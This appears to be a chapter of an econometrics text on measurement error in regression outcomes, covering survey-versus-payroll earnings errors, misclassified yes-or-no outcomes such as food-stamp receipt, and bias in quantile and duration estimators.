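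If the average shortfall is the same at every x, only the intercept changes, but if it depends on x, the slopes change too. For example, journalists miss more deaths in regions with poor communications, and communications may also affect the amount of violence. A regression of reported deaths on phone coverage then mixes its effect on violence with its effect on reporting.

An error spread that varies with x affects only precision if the error is symmetric, but it causes bias if the error is one-sided, because the average of a one-sided error grows with its spread. Suppose the shortfall follows a half-normal distribution (the right half of a bell curve centered on zero) with scale σ. Its mean is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. If σ rises from 1 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, the average shortfall grows from 0.8 to 1.6, and the slope is too low by 0.8.

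Undercounting the outcome by a constant percentage biases the slopes when the outcome is in levels but not when it is in logs. If every region records 60% of its deaths, the error in log deaths is ln(0.6) = −0.51 everywhere, so the slopes are unaffected. In a regression of the number of deaths, the same undercount shrinks every slope by 40%.

Survey reports of government benefits have a similar fault on a large scale. Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, linked more than two decades of the Census Bureau's earnings survey to administrative records for eighteen kinds of income and benefit. The bias exceeded 40% for nearly half of these variables, mainly because some recipients did not report receiving anything. If 40% of recipients in every group leave out a benefit, whatever its amount, average reported benefits are 0.6m*(x), and a regression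 in dollars understates every difference between groups by 40%. Taking logarithms does not solve the problem, because most people receive nothing and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Millimet and Parmeter suggest two remedies. The first, stochastic frontier analysis, which economists developed to measure inefficiency in firms, assumes one distribution for the one-sided error and another for the ordinary noise, and estimates both along with the slopes. The second assumes that the average error has the form μ·exp(δx) and uses nonlinear least squares to fit it together with a straight line for the true mean. Both did well in simulations when their assumptions held, but wrong assumptions about the errors could seriously distort the estimates. The second method also treats curvature in the data as error, so it requires the true relationship to be linear.

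### Earnings reports and payroll records

Payroll records can help show which of these patterns earnings reports follow. In *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, Bound and Krueger (1989) compared the earnings that Americans gave in the March surveys of 1977 and 1978 with the wages their employers had reported to Social Security for payroll tax. They started with 27,485 heads of household, found 18,048 of them in both surveys, and matched 9,137 of those to a Social Security record. Keeping only private-sector employees with earnings in both years, and excluding the self-employed, people in jobs with tips and people whose earnings the Census Bureau had imputed, left 2,924 men and 465 women. A match required consistent answers about age, race and education, so these people may have been more careful respondents than most.

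Social Security recorded earnings only up to the taxable maximum, which was $16,500 in 1977. Nearly half of the men's earnings were above it, but only about 5% of the women's. Leaving out the men at the ceiling would be safe if the error were unrelated to true earnings, but that was what the study set out to test. Bound and Krueger therefore estimated what the uncapped records would have looked like:

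1. They modeled the log record in each year as a linear function of both survey answers plus normally distributed noise. For a worker below the ceiling, the likelihood used the recorded amount. For a worker at the ceiling, it used the probability that earnings were at least that high. Economists call this a Tobit model, here with two equations.
2. From the estimated coefficients and the variances of the survey answers, they calculated the variances and covariances that the records would have had without a ceiling.
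3. Since the error is the answer minus the record, its variance and its covariance with true earnings followed by subtraction.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the errors are normally distributed. Among men below the ceiling, 12% reported their earnings to the exact dollar and over 40% were within 2.5%, while a few were very far off. The errors therefore have a spike at zero and long tails, which a normal distribution lacks. Bound and Krueger re-estimated the model without the exact and the extreme answers and reached the same qualitative conclusions.

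For men in 1977, the variance of true log earnings was 0.529, the variance of the error was 0.116 and their covariance was −0.104, so d = 0.104/0.529, or about 0.2. The variance of the survey answers was 0.529 + 0.116 − 2(0.104) = 0.437, which is less than the variance of true log earnings, as in Nalewaik's early growth figures. The men's answers also look like best guesses, since regressing true log earnings on them gave a slope of 0.97. The slope for a best guess is exactly 1, because a best guess is uncorrelated with its own error. Women's errors showed almost no mean reversion, with a covariance of −0.005 and a d of about 0.01. Most of the women answered for themselves and most of the men did not, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because men who answered for themselves were hardly more accurate than the other men.

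A d of 0.2 suggests that regressions of men's earnings understate every slope by a fifth. Bound and Krueger checked this by regressing the error on schooling, age, weeks worked, race, marital status and place of residence. These predictors explained only 1% to 2% of the variance of men's errors and 5% to 9% of women's. For men, the coefficient on a year of schooling was 0.000 in 1976 and −0.002 in 1977. If a year of schooling raised true earnings by 7%, the coefficient under simple mean reversion would be −0.2 × 0.07 = −0.014. The 1977 estimate has a standard error of 0.003, so it is four standard errors from that value. Bound and Krueger concluded that survey errors cause little bias when earnings are the outcome.

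### How errors can revert to the mean without biasing slopes

The two findings are compatible because the simple model assumes that people's answers fall back toward the average of the whole population. They may instead fall back toward the average for people like them. Here are four invented workers, with earnings in thousands of dollars:

| Years of schooling | True earnings | Answers pulled toward own group's average | Answers pulled toward overall average |
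|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| 12 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 16 | 50 | 54 | 50 |
| 16 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| Slope per year of schooling | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In both of the last two columns, the covariance of the error with true earnings is −40 and the variance of true earnings is 200, so d is 0.2. But in the third column the errors cancel within each schooling group, so the slope is right, while in the fourth the slope is a fifth too small.

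More generally, let a be the rate at which answers shrink the differences between groups, and k the rate at which they shrink the differences within groups:

u = −a(m*(x) − μ) − k(y* − m*(x)) + noise

The second term averages zero at every x, so the slopes shrink by the factor 1 − a, whatever the value of k. The overall rate d is a weighted average of a and k, d = aR² + k(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance of true earnings that lies between groups. The bias in a slope therefore cannot be worked out from a validation study that reports only d. If R² is 0.3, Bound and Krueger's d of 0.2 is consistent with a = 0 and k = 0.28. The split between a and k also depends on the predictors in the equation, because an error that cancels within schooling groups may not cancel within occupations.

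Memory is one reason k might exceed a. People know roughly what someone in their job earns in a normal year, but they may forget a bonus or some weeks without work. Hyslop and Townsend (2018), in *Earnings dynamics and measurement error in matched survey and administrative data*, linked eight years of a New Zealand household survey to employers' monthly tax returns and found this pattern. Respondents appeared to leave out 5% to 10% of the lasting differences in pay between people, but more than 20% of a person's departures from their own average. Age, sex, ethnicity and education explained almost none of the gap between the two sources.

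More recent American data allow a direct check. Bollinger and colleagues ran the same wage regression on both kinds of earnings for 2015 to 2019. These are some of the results for men who answered the earnings question in both years of the survey:

| Coefficient in a regression of log earnings | Recorded earnings | Survey earnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0.633 | 0.581 | −0.052 |
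| Master's degree | 0.865 | 0.774 | −0.091 |
| Some college, no degree | 0.075 | 0.085 | +0.010 |
| Black | −0.422 | −0.307 | +0.115 |
| Hispanic | −0.127 | −0.176 | −0.049 |

When Bollinger and colleagues regressed these men's survey earnings on their recorded earnings, the slope was between 0.76 and 0.79 in each year. Uniform mean reversion at that rate would have cut the coefficient on a bachelor's degree to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.58. The gap for Black men was 27% smaller in the survey than in the records, while the gap for Hispanic men was 39% larger. No single shrinkage factor would correct both, so an economist interested in one coefficient needs to know how the error varies with that predictor.

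### Errors in the records

All these estimates of d treat the records as the truth. Suppose instead that the record is r = y* + w, where w is classical error. The economist then calculates the survey's error as y − r, which equals u − w, and its covariance with the record is

Cov(u − w, r) = Cov(u, y*) − Var(w)

The last term is negative even if the survey error is classical. When a record is too high by chance, the survey answer looks too low by comparison, so the survey error appears mean-reverting when it is not.

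If survey error is classical, error in the payroll records could account for Bound and Krueger's result only if Var(w) were 0.104, which leaves 0.116 − 0.104 = 0.012 for the survey. The records would then account for nine-tenths of the disagreement, which is hard to believe when the survey respondents were answering from memory. However, the 0.104 comes from a covariance that relies on the normal model for the men above the ceiling. Among men below it in both years, the covariance was −0.051 and the variance of the error 0.114, so the records would need to account for only 45% of the disagreement. Dropping men because of their records distorts these figures somewhat, but a split like that is much more plausible.

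Bound and Krueger had considered the objection and pointed out that women showed almost no mean reversion, although nobody had reason to think that Social Security kept better records for women. The results were also nearly the same for men with a single employer, whose records should be the most complete. These arguments are reasonable, though the first rests on only 465 women.

Hyslop and Townsend estimated the errors in both sources together. Their model splits true earnings into lasting and temporary changes, and the eight years of data help to separate temporary changes from errors. They fitted it to 4,572 people with earnings in both sources every year. When they assumed that the tax data were correct, the survey error fell by 0.80 for each unit of men's temporary earnings and by 0.27 for women's. When they allowed classical error in the tax data, the estimates became +0.64 for men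 and +0.17 for women, with standard errors of 0.41 and 0.16. The mean reversion disappeared, but these estimates are too imprecise to show much about what replaced it. Every version of the model also failed a formal test of fit. Their earlier finding that people forget temporary earnings more than lasting ones could also come from errors in the tax data, since random errors largely average out over eight years but remain in any single year.

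Studies in other countries disagree in much the same way. When Kapteyn and Ypma (2007) allowed for records linked to the wrong person in Swedish data, most of the mean reversion disappeared. In Germany, Thurow found that errors were negatively related to the employers' figures, although people at every level of income understated their pay on average. Thurow also describes a reanalysis of Bound and Krueger's data in which most of the mean reversion came from a few men with very low recorded earnings who reported far more in the survey. These men may have greatly exaggerated their earnings, but a wrong link or unrecorded work would produce the same pattern.

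The dispute matters less than it seems to for many wage regressions. Bollinger and colleagues predicted recorded earnings from education, experience, race and city size, and then regressed survey earnings on the predictions. The slope was 0.98 to 1.00 for men in 2015 to 2019, and classical error in the records does not bias it. Because the predictions vary only between groups, the regression estimates 1 − a but not k. Bollinger and colleagues interpret the slope as evidence that the survey error is close to classical, but answers that revert to the mean within groups would give the same slope. Either way, the survey error changes little with predicted earnings, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the resulting bias in wage regressions is 10% or less.

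We also cannot determine from the regression which source gives the more accurate estimate of a particular coefficient. If Black men have more earnings that employers do not report, the records overstate the racial gap and the survey figure is closer to the truth.

The dispute matters much more for predictors that change earnings temporarily, such as a layoff or a spell of overtime. If men's survey answers leave out 80% of temporary changes, as Hyslop and Townsend's first model implies, a regression of survey earnings on short layoffs captures only a fifth of the loss. If instead the errors are in the tax data and the survey error is classical, the same regression estimates the loss correctly on average.

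## Errors in yes-or-no, quantile and duration outcomes

Classical error in the outcome does not bias linear regression, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This protection is missing in two common situations. The error in a yes-or-no outcome cannot be classical, and even classical error can bias estimates of quantities other than averages, such as the 90th percentile of wages or the weekly chance of finding a job.

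Economists call error in a yes-or-no outcome misclassification. Suppose a survey asks households whether they receive food stamps, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. The outcome error u, the recorded answer minus the true one, is 0 or −1 for households that receive them and 0 or +1 for households that do not. Let a0 be the share of true noes recorded as yes, and a1 the share of true yeses recorded as no. The average error is a0 among the true noes and −a1 among the true yeses, so the slope of the error on the truth is −(a0 + a1). The error is therefore mean-reverting at the rate d = a0 + a1, which is positive if there are any mistakes.

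### Building the mistakes into the model

Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, added both kinds of mistake to the standard models of yes-or-no outcomes. In those models the true probability of a yes is F(xβ), where xβ is a weighted sum of the predictors, known as the index, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A probit model uses the cumulative normal distribution for F, and a logit model uses a similar S-shaped curve. If the error rates are the same for everybody, recorded yeses come from the true yeses that the survey gets right and the true noes that it gets wrong:

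P(recorded yes | x) = (1 − a1)F(xβ) + a0[1 − F(xβ)] = a0 + (1 − a0 − a1)F(xβ)

The recorded probability therefore runs from a0 to 1 − a1 instead of from 0 to 1. Differentiating with respect to x shows that each predictor's marginal effect, the change in probability for a small change in the predictor, is multiplied by 1 − a0 − a1. With a0 = 5% and a1 = 15%, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two groups appears as 8 points. The slopes in a linear regression of the recorded answer shrink by the same factor. Mean reversion in earnings reports can cancel out within each schooling group and leave the slopes unchanged, but misclassification at constant rates cannot, because the errors cancel at a given x only if false yeses and false noes happen to be equally numerous there.

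The model requires a0 + a1 < 1, which means that the survey records a yes more often for true yeses than for true noes. If the sum equals 1, the recorded answers contain no information about the truth, and if it exceeds 1, every slope has the wrong sign. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether the sum is above or below 1, because in a probit or logit, replacing a0 with 1 − a1, a1 with 1 − a0 and β with −β gives the same recorded probabilities. Still, the condition is weak, since few surveys are wrong often enough to violate it.

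An ordinary probit, which ignores misclassification, has a further problem. Suppose the survey gets 2% of answers wrong in each direction:

| True index | True probability of a yes | Recorded probability | Index at which a probit gives the recorded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.828 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.958 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 2.03 |

All marginal effects shrink by only 4%, but the step from 2 to 3 in the index now looks like a step of 0.3. The recorded probability of a yes levels off at 0.98, which no probit curve does, so the outcome error has created functional-form misspecification. At an index of 3, about one case in 740 is a true no, but one in 47 is recorded as a no. Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that make the data most probable, so it flattens the curve to accommodate answers that should be almost impossible.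 How much it flattens the curve depends on how many cases lie at the extremes. In simulations that Hausman describes, a 2% misclassification rate was enough to cause significant bias even in large samples.

### The job-change estimates

The remedy is to estimate a0 and a1 together with β by maximum likelihood or nonlinear least squares. Estimates of a0 and a1 well above zero are evidence of misclassification. The information about a0 and a1 comes mostly from observations with extreme values of the index. If the survey records a job change for 4% of the workers who almost certainly stayed in their jobs, then a0 is about 4%. In a probit, the estimates also depend on the assumed normal distribution, including the shape of its tails.

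The 1998 article also gives a method that assumes only that F never falls as the index rises:

1. Choose β so that, in as many pairs of cases as possible, the case with the higher index also has the higher recorded outcome. This is the maximum rank correlation estimator, which the economist Aaron Han proposed in 1987.
2. Fit the recorded answers with the closest curve that never falls as the index rises, a technique known as isotonic regression. If the index covers a wide enough range, the floor of this curve estimates a0 and its ceiling estimates 1 − a1.

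Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton applied both methods to whether workers in the Current Population Survey, the Census Bureau survey discussed earlier, had changed jobs. Hausman gives the estimated error rates:

| Method | Stayers recorded as changers (a0) | Changers recorded as stayers (a1) | Shrinkage factor 1 − a0 − a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit with misclassification | 6% | 31% | 0.63 |
| Rank correlation and isotonic regression | 4% | 40% | 0.56 |

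These estimates imply that a factor that actually raises the probability of a job change by 10 percentage points appears to raise it by about 6. Many of the probit coefficients changed a great deal once the model allowed for misclassification, and most then changed little when it also dropped the assumption of normally distributed errors.

The smaller of the two error rates can distort the data as much as the larger one, because it applies to workers who stay in their jobs, and most workers do. Suppose that a tenth of workers actually change jobs. With the probit's error rates, the survey correctly records a change for 6.9% of all workers and wrongly records one for 5.4%, so 44% of the recorded changers never changed jobs.

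Effects corrected with the second factor are an eighth larger than those corrected with the first, so the standard errors alone understate the uncertainty, although Hausman regards the two sets of estimates as quite similar and very precise. Both methods also infer the error rates from the survey itself, without employer records to check who had really changed jobs.

### Food stamps and errors that vary between households

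Such records exist for food stamps, the largest American welfare program. Meyer, Mittag and Goerge (2020), in *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation*, linked the complete lists of recipients in two states to three major surveys. The complete lists let them check "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, which most earlier studies could not do. The links were unusually reliable because the program had verified recipients' Social Security numbers before paying benefits.

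Among households that received food stamps, 23% did not appear as recipients in the Survey of Income and Program Participation, 35% in the American Community Survey and 50% in the Current Population Survey. A much smaller share of non-recipients were recorded as recipients, but these false positives still affected the totals because most households receive no food stamps. A large minority of the false positives were answers that the Census Bureau had filled in for households that gave none. The differences between the surveys suggest that survey design affects error rates. Meyer and Mittag (2019), in *Misreporting of Government Transfers*, found fewer unreported benefits in a survey that specialized in food and attribute this partly to its shorter recall period.

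Both false yeses and false noes varied with income, race and other household traits, so doubling the Current Population Survey estimates would not correct them. Doubling would work if the errors were unrelated to household traits and false yeses were negligible, because the survey would then halve every difference in participation between groups. The surveys understated participation by single parents, non-white households and the elderly, and they understated how steeply participation falls as income rises. Most associations, including those with age, education and family type, still had the right sign.

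When the error rates depend on x, the recorded probability is

m(x) = a0(x) + [1 − a0(x) − a1(x)]F(xβ)

and its slope contains changes in the error rates as well as changes in participation. An invented example with no false yeses shows what happens to the simple correction. Half of the households have low incomes, and 60% of these receive food stamps. Among the other half, with higher incomes, 20% do. The true gap is 40 points. The last column divides the recorded gap by one minus the average failure rate among recipients, which the analyst is assumed to know.

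| Recipients who fail to report (low, higher income) | Recorded participation (low, higher income) | Recorded gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30% | 42%, 14% | 28 | 40 |
| 20%, 50% | 48%, 10% | 38 | 52 |
| 40%, 10% | 36%, 18% | 18 | 27 |

The correction is exact in the first row, where failure to report is equally common in both groups. In the second, higher-income recipients more often fail to report. This widens the recorded gap and by chance offsets most of the shrinkage, so the uncorrected figure is off by 2 points and the corrected one by 12. In the third, the correction helps but is too small. An analyst without records would be in a worse position, because the estimators take a0 and a1 from the shape of the recorded curve, which changes when error rates vary with x.

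Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, used linked food-stamp records to see how such corrections work in practice. They first derived the bias of an ordinary probit when the errors may be related to the predictors and to unobserved traits. The formulas imply that in most situations the coefficients are too close to zero. Constant error rates shrink all marginal effects by the same proportion, but probit coefficients need not shrink uniformly, so their relative sizes can also be wrong.

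They then compared estimators that use different amounts of information about the errors. Estimators that assumed the errors were unrelated to the predictors were sensitive to the assumed curve, and they increased the bias in every case examined when the errors were related to the predictors. Estimators that let the error rates vary with household traits did well, provided the analyst had an accurate model of misreporting or records to estimate one from. Adding outside information, such as the overall rate of underreporting, made the results less sensitive to mistakes in that model.

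The finding makes a correction based on constant error rates hard to justify without evidence that the rates are constant. An uncorrected probit is also biased, but at least the usual direction of its bias is known. Nobody has made the same comparison for job changes, so the finding does not show that the 1998 model is wrong about them.

### Checking only the yeses

Some surveys check only one of the two answers. In Ghana, interviewers for a national health survey asked people who reported belonging to the public insurance scheme to show their membership card. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025), in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*, study what an analyst can do with such checks. Counting only people with a card as members removes the false yeses but leaves the false noes, and it adds new false noes because some genuine members could not find their cards. In a 1996 American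 survey, only about 77% of those who reported private health insurance could produce a card at the interview.

Removing one kind of error in this way does not necessarily reduce the bias. The probability that the checked data show membership is a product:

P(shown as member | x) = P(member | x) × P(shown as member | member, x)

Suppose 60% of one group are members and the data capture half of them, while 50% of another group are members and the data capture 80% of them. Even after checking removes every false yes, the data show membership rates of 30% and 40%, which reverses the ranking of the two groups.

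Denteh and Nguimkeu therefore model membership and misreporting jointly, and allow the unobserved causes of the two to be related. In the Ghanaian data, both the original answers and the checked ones implied that education, religion and ethnicity were positively associated with membership, but the joint models implied negative associations. The checked data show only the product of two factors, and a probability of 0.3 could be 0.6 × 0.5 or 0.5 × 0.6. The new signs are therefore only as credible as the assumptions used to separate the factors.

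### Quantile regression

Error in a continuous outcome, unlike error in a yes-or-no outcome, can be classical, but even classical error can bias some estimators. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, fits a separate line for each chosen quantile of the outcome. For example, the line for the 90th percentile of wages shows the wage that 90% of workers at each level of schooling earn less than. If this line is steeper than the median line, wages are more unequal among better-educated workers. Economists often use quantile regression to study inequality for this reason.

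Hausman simulated 10,000 cases with one predictor and an outcome whose spread grew with the predictor, then added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the outcome. The estimated slopes were:

| Quantile | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| 25th percentile | 0.064 | 0.234 |
| Median | 0.254 | 0.303 |
| 75th percentile | 0.549 | 0.329 |
| 90th percentile | 0.795 | 0.368 |

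The slope at the 90th percentile exceeds the slope at the 10th by 0.785 without noise and by 0.090 with it. An analyst with the noisy data would conclude that the predictor raises all parts of the distribution by about the same amount, when it hardly affects the bottom. The average slope would be correct in both cases.

The reason is that quantiles, unlike averages, do not add. Hausman, Luo and Palmer (2016), in *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, give an example with two groups. The true outcome is normal with mean zero in both, with a variance of 1 when x = 0 and 4 when x = 1. A quantile of a normal distribution with mean zero is its standard deviation times z, where z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. The true slope is therefore (√4 − √1)z = z. Noise with a variance of 1 raises the two variances to 2 and 5, and the slope becomes

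(√5 − √2)z = 0.82z

At the 90th percentile, z is 1.28, so the slope drops from 1.28 to 1.05. At the median, z is zero and the slope doesn't change. Noise adds the same amount to both variances, which widens the narrow distribution proportionally more than the wide one and brings their standard deviations closer together. With a noise variance of 4, the slope would be (√8 − √5)z = 0.59z.

If the true outcome had the same spread at every x, all quantile lines would be parallel and noise would not affect their slopes. The bias therefore appears only when the slopes differ, which is what quantile regression is meant to detect. In a later version of the paper, Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove that, with a single nonnegative predictor and noise that can take any value, every estimated slope lies strictly between the smallest and the largest true slope, which they call compression bias.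 The median slope can also be biased. In one of their simulations, noise with a variance of 4 changed the slope by +0.156 at the 10th percentile, +0.027 at the median and −0.215 at the 90th.

### Separating rank from noise

In 2001 Hausman had no solution to this problem. The method that Hausman, Liu and colleagues later developed starts from a person's rank r, the share of people with the same predictors whose true outcome is lower. Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1. The true outcome is xβ(r), where the coefficients β(r) may differ at each rank, and the recorded outcome adds noise e with density f. Averaging over the unknown rank gives the density of the recorded outcome:

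p(y | x) = ∫ f(y − xβ(r)) dr, with r running from 0 to 1

A worker with a very high recorded wage may have a high rank or a large positive error. The method allows for both possibilities for each worker and finds the coefficients and noise distribution that make all the recorded outcomes most probable. The economists approximate each coefficient by connected straight segments with 15 joints, and the noise density by a mixture of three normal distributions.

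The two explanations can be separated because the noise has the same distribution at every x, while the spread of the true outcome changes with x. Separating them requires noise that is independent of the predictors and the true outcome, a true outcome that rises with rank at every x, and at least one continuous predictor whose effect varies with rank. In simulations with 100,000 cases, the average error in the two slopes was 0.6% and 1.5% of their true size, compared with 12% and 22% for ordinary quantile regression.

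The method needs a lot of data because noise blurs the detail it is meant to recover. If the noise is normal, the bound on the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the sample size. Going from 10,000 cases to 100 million would halve the bound, compared with a hundredfold reduction for an ordinary regression coefficient.

Hausman, Liu and colleagues applied the method to the weekly wages of white American-born men aged 40 to 49 in census data from 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, with 60,000 to 98,000 men in each year. They regressed log wages on years of education and experience. Quantile regression and the corrected method both show that the return to education became more unequal after 1980, but the corrected estimates put much more of the increase at the very top. In 2000, the corrected return to a year of education at the 98th percentile was 15 log points higher than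 the quantile regression estimate. It was over three times the corrected return anywhere else in the distribution, compared with a twofold difference under quantile regression. In 1990, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

The exact size of the return at the top is uncertain. The corrected estimates for 2000 imply that top earners gained 27 log points more from a year of education than the bottom three-quarters did, a difference that compounds to a factor of nearly three over four years of college. Confidence intervals are wide at such extreme quantiles. The method also treats any influence on wages unrelated to education, experience and rank as noise, so it may remove real pay differences along with reporting errors.

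Its assumption of classical error is doubtful for reported earnings as well. If answers shrink differences within groups at the rate k, as in the earlier model of earnings reports, and b is the slope of the group averages, the slope at each quantile becomes

b + (1 − k)(β(τ) − b)

where β(τ) is the true slope at quantile τ. Least squares estimates b and is unaffected. But with k = 0.28, a value consistent with Bound and Krueger's results for men, the differences between quantile slopes shrink by 28% before any noise enters. The new method removes the effect of the noise and not this shrinkage. On that account, its estimates of inequality in the returns to education would be too low.

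*Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable* (Su, 2026) extends the approach to predictors that are related to a person's unobserved rank. Schooling is one such predictor if able people both study longer and earn more. The extension needs an instrument, which in this example is a variable that shifts schooling but is unrelated to rank. In Su's simulations, correcting for the relationship between the predictor and rank while ignoring the outcome error still left substantial bias.

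### Durations and rank estimators

Economists who study unemployment often model the hazard, which is the probability that a person finds work in a given week if still unemployed at its start. Survey answers about the length of unemployment are unreliable. Hausman cites evidence that about 37% of unemployed workers in the Current Population Survey overstated how long they had been out of work. Errors were more common for long spells, and many answers clustered at whole months, such as four or eight weeks. A wrong duration puts a worker in the wrong week's comparison between those who found jobs and those still looking, which obscures the differences between groups.

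Hausman and Jason Abrevaya showed in 1999 that such errors make the usual estimators of duration models inconsistent, so the bias remains however large the sample. The one exception they found was the Weibull model, which requires a hazard that only rises or only falls over time and cannot handle spells still in progress when the data ended. In their simulations, the coefficients of the standard models were too close to zero, as happens when a predictor is measured with error.

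Their alternative was to use only the order of the durations. The maximum rank correlation estimator from the job-change study works here unchanged, since it only compares pairs of cases. If one worker was unemployed for 24 weeks and reports 26, and another was unemployed for 10 and reports 8, both answers are wrong but the pair is still in the right order. Some pairs may even be reported in the wrong order, provided that longer true durations tend to produce longer reports. Formally, for any number of weeks c, the probability of reporting more than c must not fall as the true duration rises. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that a true yes must be at least as likely as a true no to be recorded as a yes, or 1 − a1 ≥ a0, which differs from the earlier condition only in that it allows equality.

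The drawback is that ranks contain no information about scale. Doubling every coefficient leaves the order of the indices unchanged, so the estimator gives the ratios between coefficients but not the number of weeks that any predictor adds.

Abrevaya and Hausman applied a rank estimator to unemployment spells in the Survey of Income and Program Participation. Many of the coefficients on demographic variables were similar to those from standard duration models. The standard models had also found that higher unemployment benefits go with significantly longer unemployment, but with the rank estimator this effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Simple attenuation cannot explain the difference, because it would have made the standard estimate too small, as error did in the simulations. One possibility is that reporting errors were related to benefits.

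If so, the rank estimator would not be safe either. It allows errors to depend on the true duration, but it assumes that people with the same true duration make the same kinds of errors, whatever their other traits. Suppose two workers were each unemployed for 20 weeks. The one with higher benefits remembers the spell better because the payments came every week, while the other tends to forget part of it. The worker with higher benefits will usually report the longer spell, and the estimator will count the pair as evidence that benefits prolong unemployment.

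## When the data cannot separate a wrong form from a wrong outcome

The rank estimator and the standard duration models disagreed about unemployment benefits. The survey answers alone cannot settle whether the duration models had the wrong form or whether benefits affected how people reported their spells. The same problem arises in any regression, for a simple reason:

1. Analysts compute specification tests and measures of fit from the predictors x and the measured outcome y. This is true of R², RESET, a comparison with a kernel regression, and a check of predictions on new cases from the same survey.
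2. Any measured conditional mean m(x) is the sum of many different pairs of true mean m*(x) and outcome bias b(x). An analyst can choose any function b(x), subtract it from every recorded outcome and call the result the true outcome. The data on x and y stay exactly as they were.
3. Each test therefore gives the same result whichever pair is correct. To choose between pairs, the analyst needs an assumption about m*(x) or b(x).

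Examining the residuals more closely does not help, because Step 2 covers the scatter of the outcomes as well as their averages. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) begins from the same point for categorical outcomes. Without some assumption about how the recorded value depends on the true one, the records imply nothing about the true distribution.

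Specification tests are still informative about m(x). If a test correctly rejects a straight line, then at least one of m*(x) and b(x) is curved, but the test doesn't show which.

The measured means 1, 4 and 5 from the earlier three-group example may come from a straight true relationship with a recording error at x = 1, or from a curved true relationship with no recording error.

| True means | Outcome bias | Error of the best line against the truth | Error of the flexible model against the truth |
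|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.222 | 0 |

The line is the better model in the first row, and the flexible model is better in the second. With a large enough sample, any reasonable test will reject the line in both rows.

Outcome bias can also go undetected, as in the earlier example with measured means of 1, 4 and 7. Suppose instead that the true means are 1, 3 and 5, and the bias is −0.5x, so that understatement grows with schooling. The measured means are 1, 2.5 and 4, which are still linear, so a test of linearity cannot detect the bias, but the slope falls from 2 to 1.5. With earnings in tens of thousands of dollars, the analyst reports that each level of schooling adds $15,000 when it actually adds $20,000.

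### Repairing the curve when the answers are wrong

A test can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct equation because the outcomes are mismeasured. Misclassification at constant rates keeps the probability of a recorded yes between a floor and a ceiling, which changes the shape of the curve. In *Alternative Versions of the RESET Test for Binary Response Index Models*, Ramalho and Ramalho (2012) simulated how often RESET detects this change. Their true outcomes followed a probit, a logit or one of two other curves, with one continuous predictor and one yes-or-no predictor. They then recorded some of the true yeses as noes, or misrecorded yeses and noes at the same rate, and repeated each experiment 10,000 times.

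The best versions of RESET detected the misclassification about as often as a test designed for that purpose. The version that adds only the square of the index was the most powerful when all the errors were false negatives, and the least powerful when both kinds of error were equally common, probably because equal error rates flatten both ends of the curve equally and a squared term mainly detects asymmetry.

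With real data, this sensitivity can alert an analyst to a problem but cannot identify its cause. In the same simulations, RESET also rejected models with the wrong curve, a missing predictor, noise whose variance changed with a predictor, or an error in a predictor. Suppose the true curve is a probit and the survey misses 20% of true yeses. At an index of 2, the true probability is 98% and the recorded one is 78%. An analyst who attributes the rejection to the probit can switch to a flexible curve, which passes the test by perfectly fitting the recorded 78% instead of the true 98%.

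Adding error rates to the model instead can be just as wrong. The cauchit, one of the curves in the simulations, approaches 0 and 1 very slowly. Its formula is 0.5 + arctan(index)/π. Over a moderate range it looks much like a probit with misclassification:

| Index | Cauchit, no mistakes | Probit, 10% of answers wrong each way | True probability under the probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
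| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.812 |
| 2 | 0.852 | 0.870 | 0.962 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.996 |

Multiplying the probit's index by 0.887 aligns the curves. Between index values of −3 and 3, the recorded probabilities then differ by at most two percentage points, which a survey of a few hundred people could hardly detect. Yet at an index of 3, one model implies that a tenth of the cases are true noes, while the other implies almost none.

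The job-change study could estimate its error rates from the survey itself because it also made an assumption about the curve. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact conditions under which this works for a logit with constant error rates. A single predictor must take at least four different values and have a nonzero slope. The model has four unknowns (two error rates, an intercept and a slope), and each value of the predictor supplies one recorded probability. An ordinary logit needs only two values. Three yes-or-no predictors are also enough, provided all three affect the outcome.

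This result assumes the curve is logistic. If the curve can have any shape, the true probability at each value of x is a separate unknown, and the two error rates are also unknown. There are then two more unknowns than recorded probabilities, however many values x takes.

If error rates are constant, the data still limit how large they can be, and so limit the true gap between groups. Suppose the recorded probability of a yes runs from 15% in one group to 75% in another, and a true yes is more likely than a true no to be recorded as a yes. Then at most 15% of true noes are recorded as yeses, and at most 25% of true yeses as noes, because the recorded probability cannot fall below the first error rate or rise above 100% minus the second. The true gap between the groups is 60 points if there are no errors and 60/0.6, or 100 points, if both error rates are at their maximum. The isotonic method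 in the job-change study avoids this uncertainty only by assuming that some workers almost certainly stayed in their jobs and others almost certainly left.

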